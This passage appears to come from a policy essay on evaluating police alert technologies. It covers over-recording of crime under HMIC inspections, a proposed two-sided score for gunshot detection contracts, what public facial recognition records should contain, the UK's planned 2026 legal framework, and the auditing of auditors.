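Police forces have responded to the inspections partly by recording crimes that did not happen. In 2014, HMIC did not look for these because earlier checks had found only one among more than 300 incidents in Kent and none among almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces. By 2021–25, forces had wrongly recorded 379 of the 16,257 crimes in the inspectors' sample, or 2.3%. The later figure includes duplicate records, so the methods may differ. But forces have a clear incentive to record too much because, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation,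 the inspectors mark them down only for failing to record crimes. One force said it had started "recording everything" after a poor grade.

New York's gunshot contract is one-sided in the same way, because it penalises missed shootings but not false alerts. A city could use this score instead:

score = (H − F / w) / (H + M).

Here H is the number of real shootings that led to an alert, M is the number missed and F is the number of false alerts. The city chooses w, the number of false alerts it would accept in return for detecting one more shooting. A perfect system scores 100% and one that never issues an alert scores zero. A negative score means the harm from false alerts outweighs the benefit of the detections. Medical statisticians use a similar measure, called net benefit, to compare diagnostic tests.

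The table applies both scores to Manhattan's 105 alerts and 30 known misses in February 2022. It assumes that 42 of the alerts were for real shootings, that the police knew of every miss and that w is 10.

| Case | Real shootings alerted on | False alerts | Missed | Contract score | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 42 | 63 | 30 | 78% | 50% |
| 165 more false alerts | 42 | 228 | 30 | 90% | 27% |
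| 1,000 more false alerts | 42 | 1,063 | 30 | 97% | −89% |
| Half the misses found | 57 | 63 | 15 | 89% | 70% |
| Only the ten surest alerts | 10 | 0 | 62 | 14% | 14% |

Adding false alerts raises the contract score and lowers the two-sided one. Under the contract, a system that found half of the missed shootings would narrowly fail the 90% target, while one that found none of them but sent 165 more false alerts would pass. The last row shows that the company could not do well on the two-sided score by sending only the alerts it was most sure of.

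If w is 10, an extra alert raises the expected score only if there is more than a one in 11 chance that it reports a real shooting. New York officers spend about 32 minutes on an unconfirmed alert, so this value of w treats one more detected shooting as worth about five hours of police time. Some cities would set w much higher. The city should choose the value before companies bid.

The formula requires the number of real alerts, which the blind assessors can estimate. Suppose they judge that 30 of the 105 alerts were gunfire and 45 were not, and cannot decide about the other 30. The score then lies between 38% and 62%. A contract that paid according to the lower figure would give the company a reason to provide clearer recordings. The number of misses should come from hospital records or test shots as well as emergency calls.

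### What a public record should contain

For a facial recognition deployment, a useful public record would contain at least:

- the place, the hours, the number of officers and the number of faces scanned;
- the software version, the threshold and the image-quality settings, with a link to the change log;
- the size of the watchlist and how many people were on it for each reason;
- the number of alerts in each band of scores, divided into confirmed, unconfirmed and unfounded;
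- the outcomes in each band, with arrests for the reason the person was listed kept apart from other arrests;
- why officers took no action, for example because they lost the person in the crowd or found nothing wrong;
- the detection rate and the number of false alerts in the latest seeded test at the same settings;
- any corrections, with the original figures.

If the Metropolitan Police added the score bands to its log, readers could estimate what a stricter threshold would have missed. Software could fill in most of the entries, which would prevent arithmetic errors like those in the current log.

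Publishing the exact score, time and place of each alert could help someone identify the person stopped. A force can reduce this risk by publishing score bands and, if it has only two or three alerts in a day, by combining the figures from several deployments. An outside auditor would still need the full records.

A record that shows only how often people use a system is much less informative. Mustafa and Husain describe KnifeHunter, software that British police forces use to identify seized knives from photographs. They acknowledge that its deployment record documents use and that nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

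### What British law is likely to require

On 4 November 2026, the British government set out plans for a law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the bodies that use the technology, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police will have to use independently tested systems, with tests for bias by age, sex and race, and may use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. The plans also include a statutory code of practice, and in extreme cases the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

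Independent testing would be an improvement, since bias tests usually measure misses and false alerts for each group. But a system can treat every group equally and still help very little. Srivastava and Sah distinguish the question of whether a system may operate from whether it deserves continued funding. The announced safeguards mainly concern the first question, whether police may use the technology.

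William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees this area, noticed a similar gap. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who would determine whether each application works, whether the new body would have enough resources, and which rules would go into the law itself rather than the code. He wants the body to have powers of audit and inspection. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

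*Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes putting general rules, safeguards and oversight in the main law and leaving detailed rules to secondary instruments. This division would suit evaluation, because the law could require forces to fix their thresholds in advance and publish their results, and the secondary instruments could specify formats and sample sizes, which will need to change with the technology.

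Until the law passes, police forces must work with what the Home Office calls a patchwork of existing requirements. In August 2026, the data protection regulator was still urging them to follow its recommendations, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

The government's announcement shows why outside evaluation is necessary. The government cites the 173 Croydon arrests as proof that the technology works. It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. In 2025 they stopped 30 and found three in breach. The number caught more than doubled because police checked almost three times as many people, while the share of those stopped who were in breach fell from 10% to 8%.

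### Who checks the checkers?

Auditors can come to share the aims of the people they audit. HMIC admitted that it had once been "a strong promoter of the target culture" that later distorted crime recording. The Home Office has a similar conflict of interest over facial recognition, because it pays for camera vans, publicises the arrests and will help write the code of practice. Companies that commission audits of their own products have a more direct interest in the results.

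Having more than one checker helps. In January 2014, before HMIC reported, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label from police crime figures because it doubted their accuracy. For alert systems, someone other than the police force or the vendor should choose the auditor, and the auditor should publish enough anonymised judgements for others to repeat the calculations.

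Good practice can also decline. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but 85.6% at the next inspection, and Devon and Cornwall Police fell from 93.4% in 2017 to 84.0%. Inspectors visit each force only every three to five years, so a small random sample every month would reveal a drop much sooner. Staff also would not know which cases the auditors would pick.

Even a two-sided score can be gamed. A gunshot detection company could combine ten doubtful bangs on New Year's Eve into one alert, so that ten mistakes counted as one. The contract therefore has to define what counts as one alert, as well as what counts as a correct one. The company might also lobby for a higher w, or for sensors in areas with few fireworks. Someone will have to revise the rules as new tricks appear, and log those revisions too.

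Staffing may be the biggest constraint for small agencies. Several police forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that they had given up central crime-recording teams because of budget cuts, although they thought the teams improved accuracy. If two assessors each spent ten minutes on every one of 400 alerts, they would need about 133 hours in total. London's police could manage that, but it is a lot for a town with a few dozen officers.

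A small town also has fewer alerts to judge. With 50 a year, the work would take about 17 hours, but the result would be imprecise. If half of the system's alerts were correct in the long run, the share in one year could easily range from 36% to 64%. Twenty such towns with the same software could share assessors and definitions. Pooling their 1,000 alerts would narrow the margin of error to about three percentage points either way, but it would not show which town was using the software carelessly. HMIC accepted the same compromise in 2014, when it could afford reliable figures only for England and Wales as a whole.
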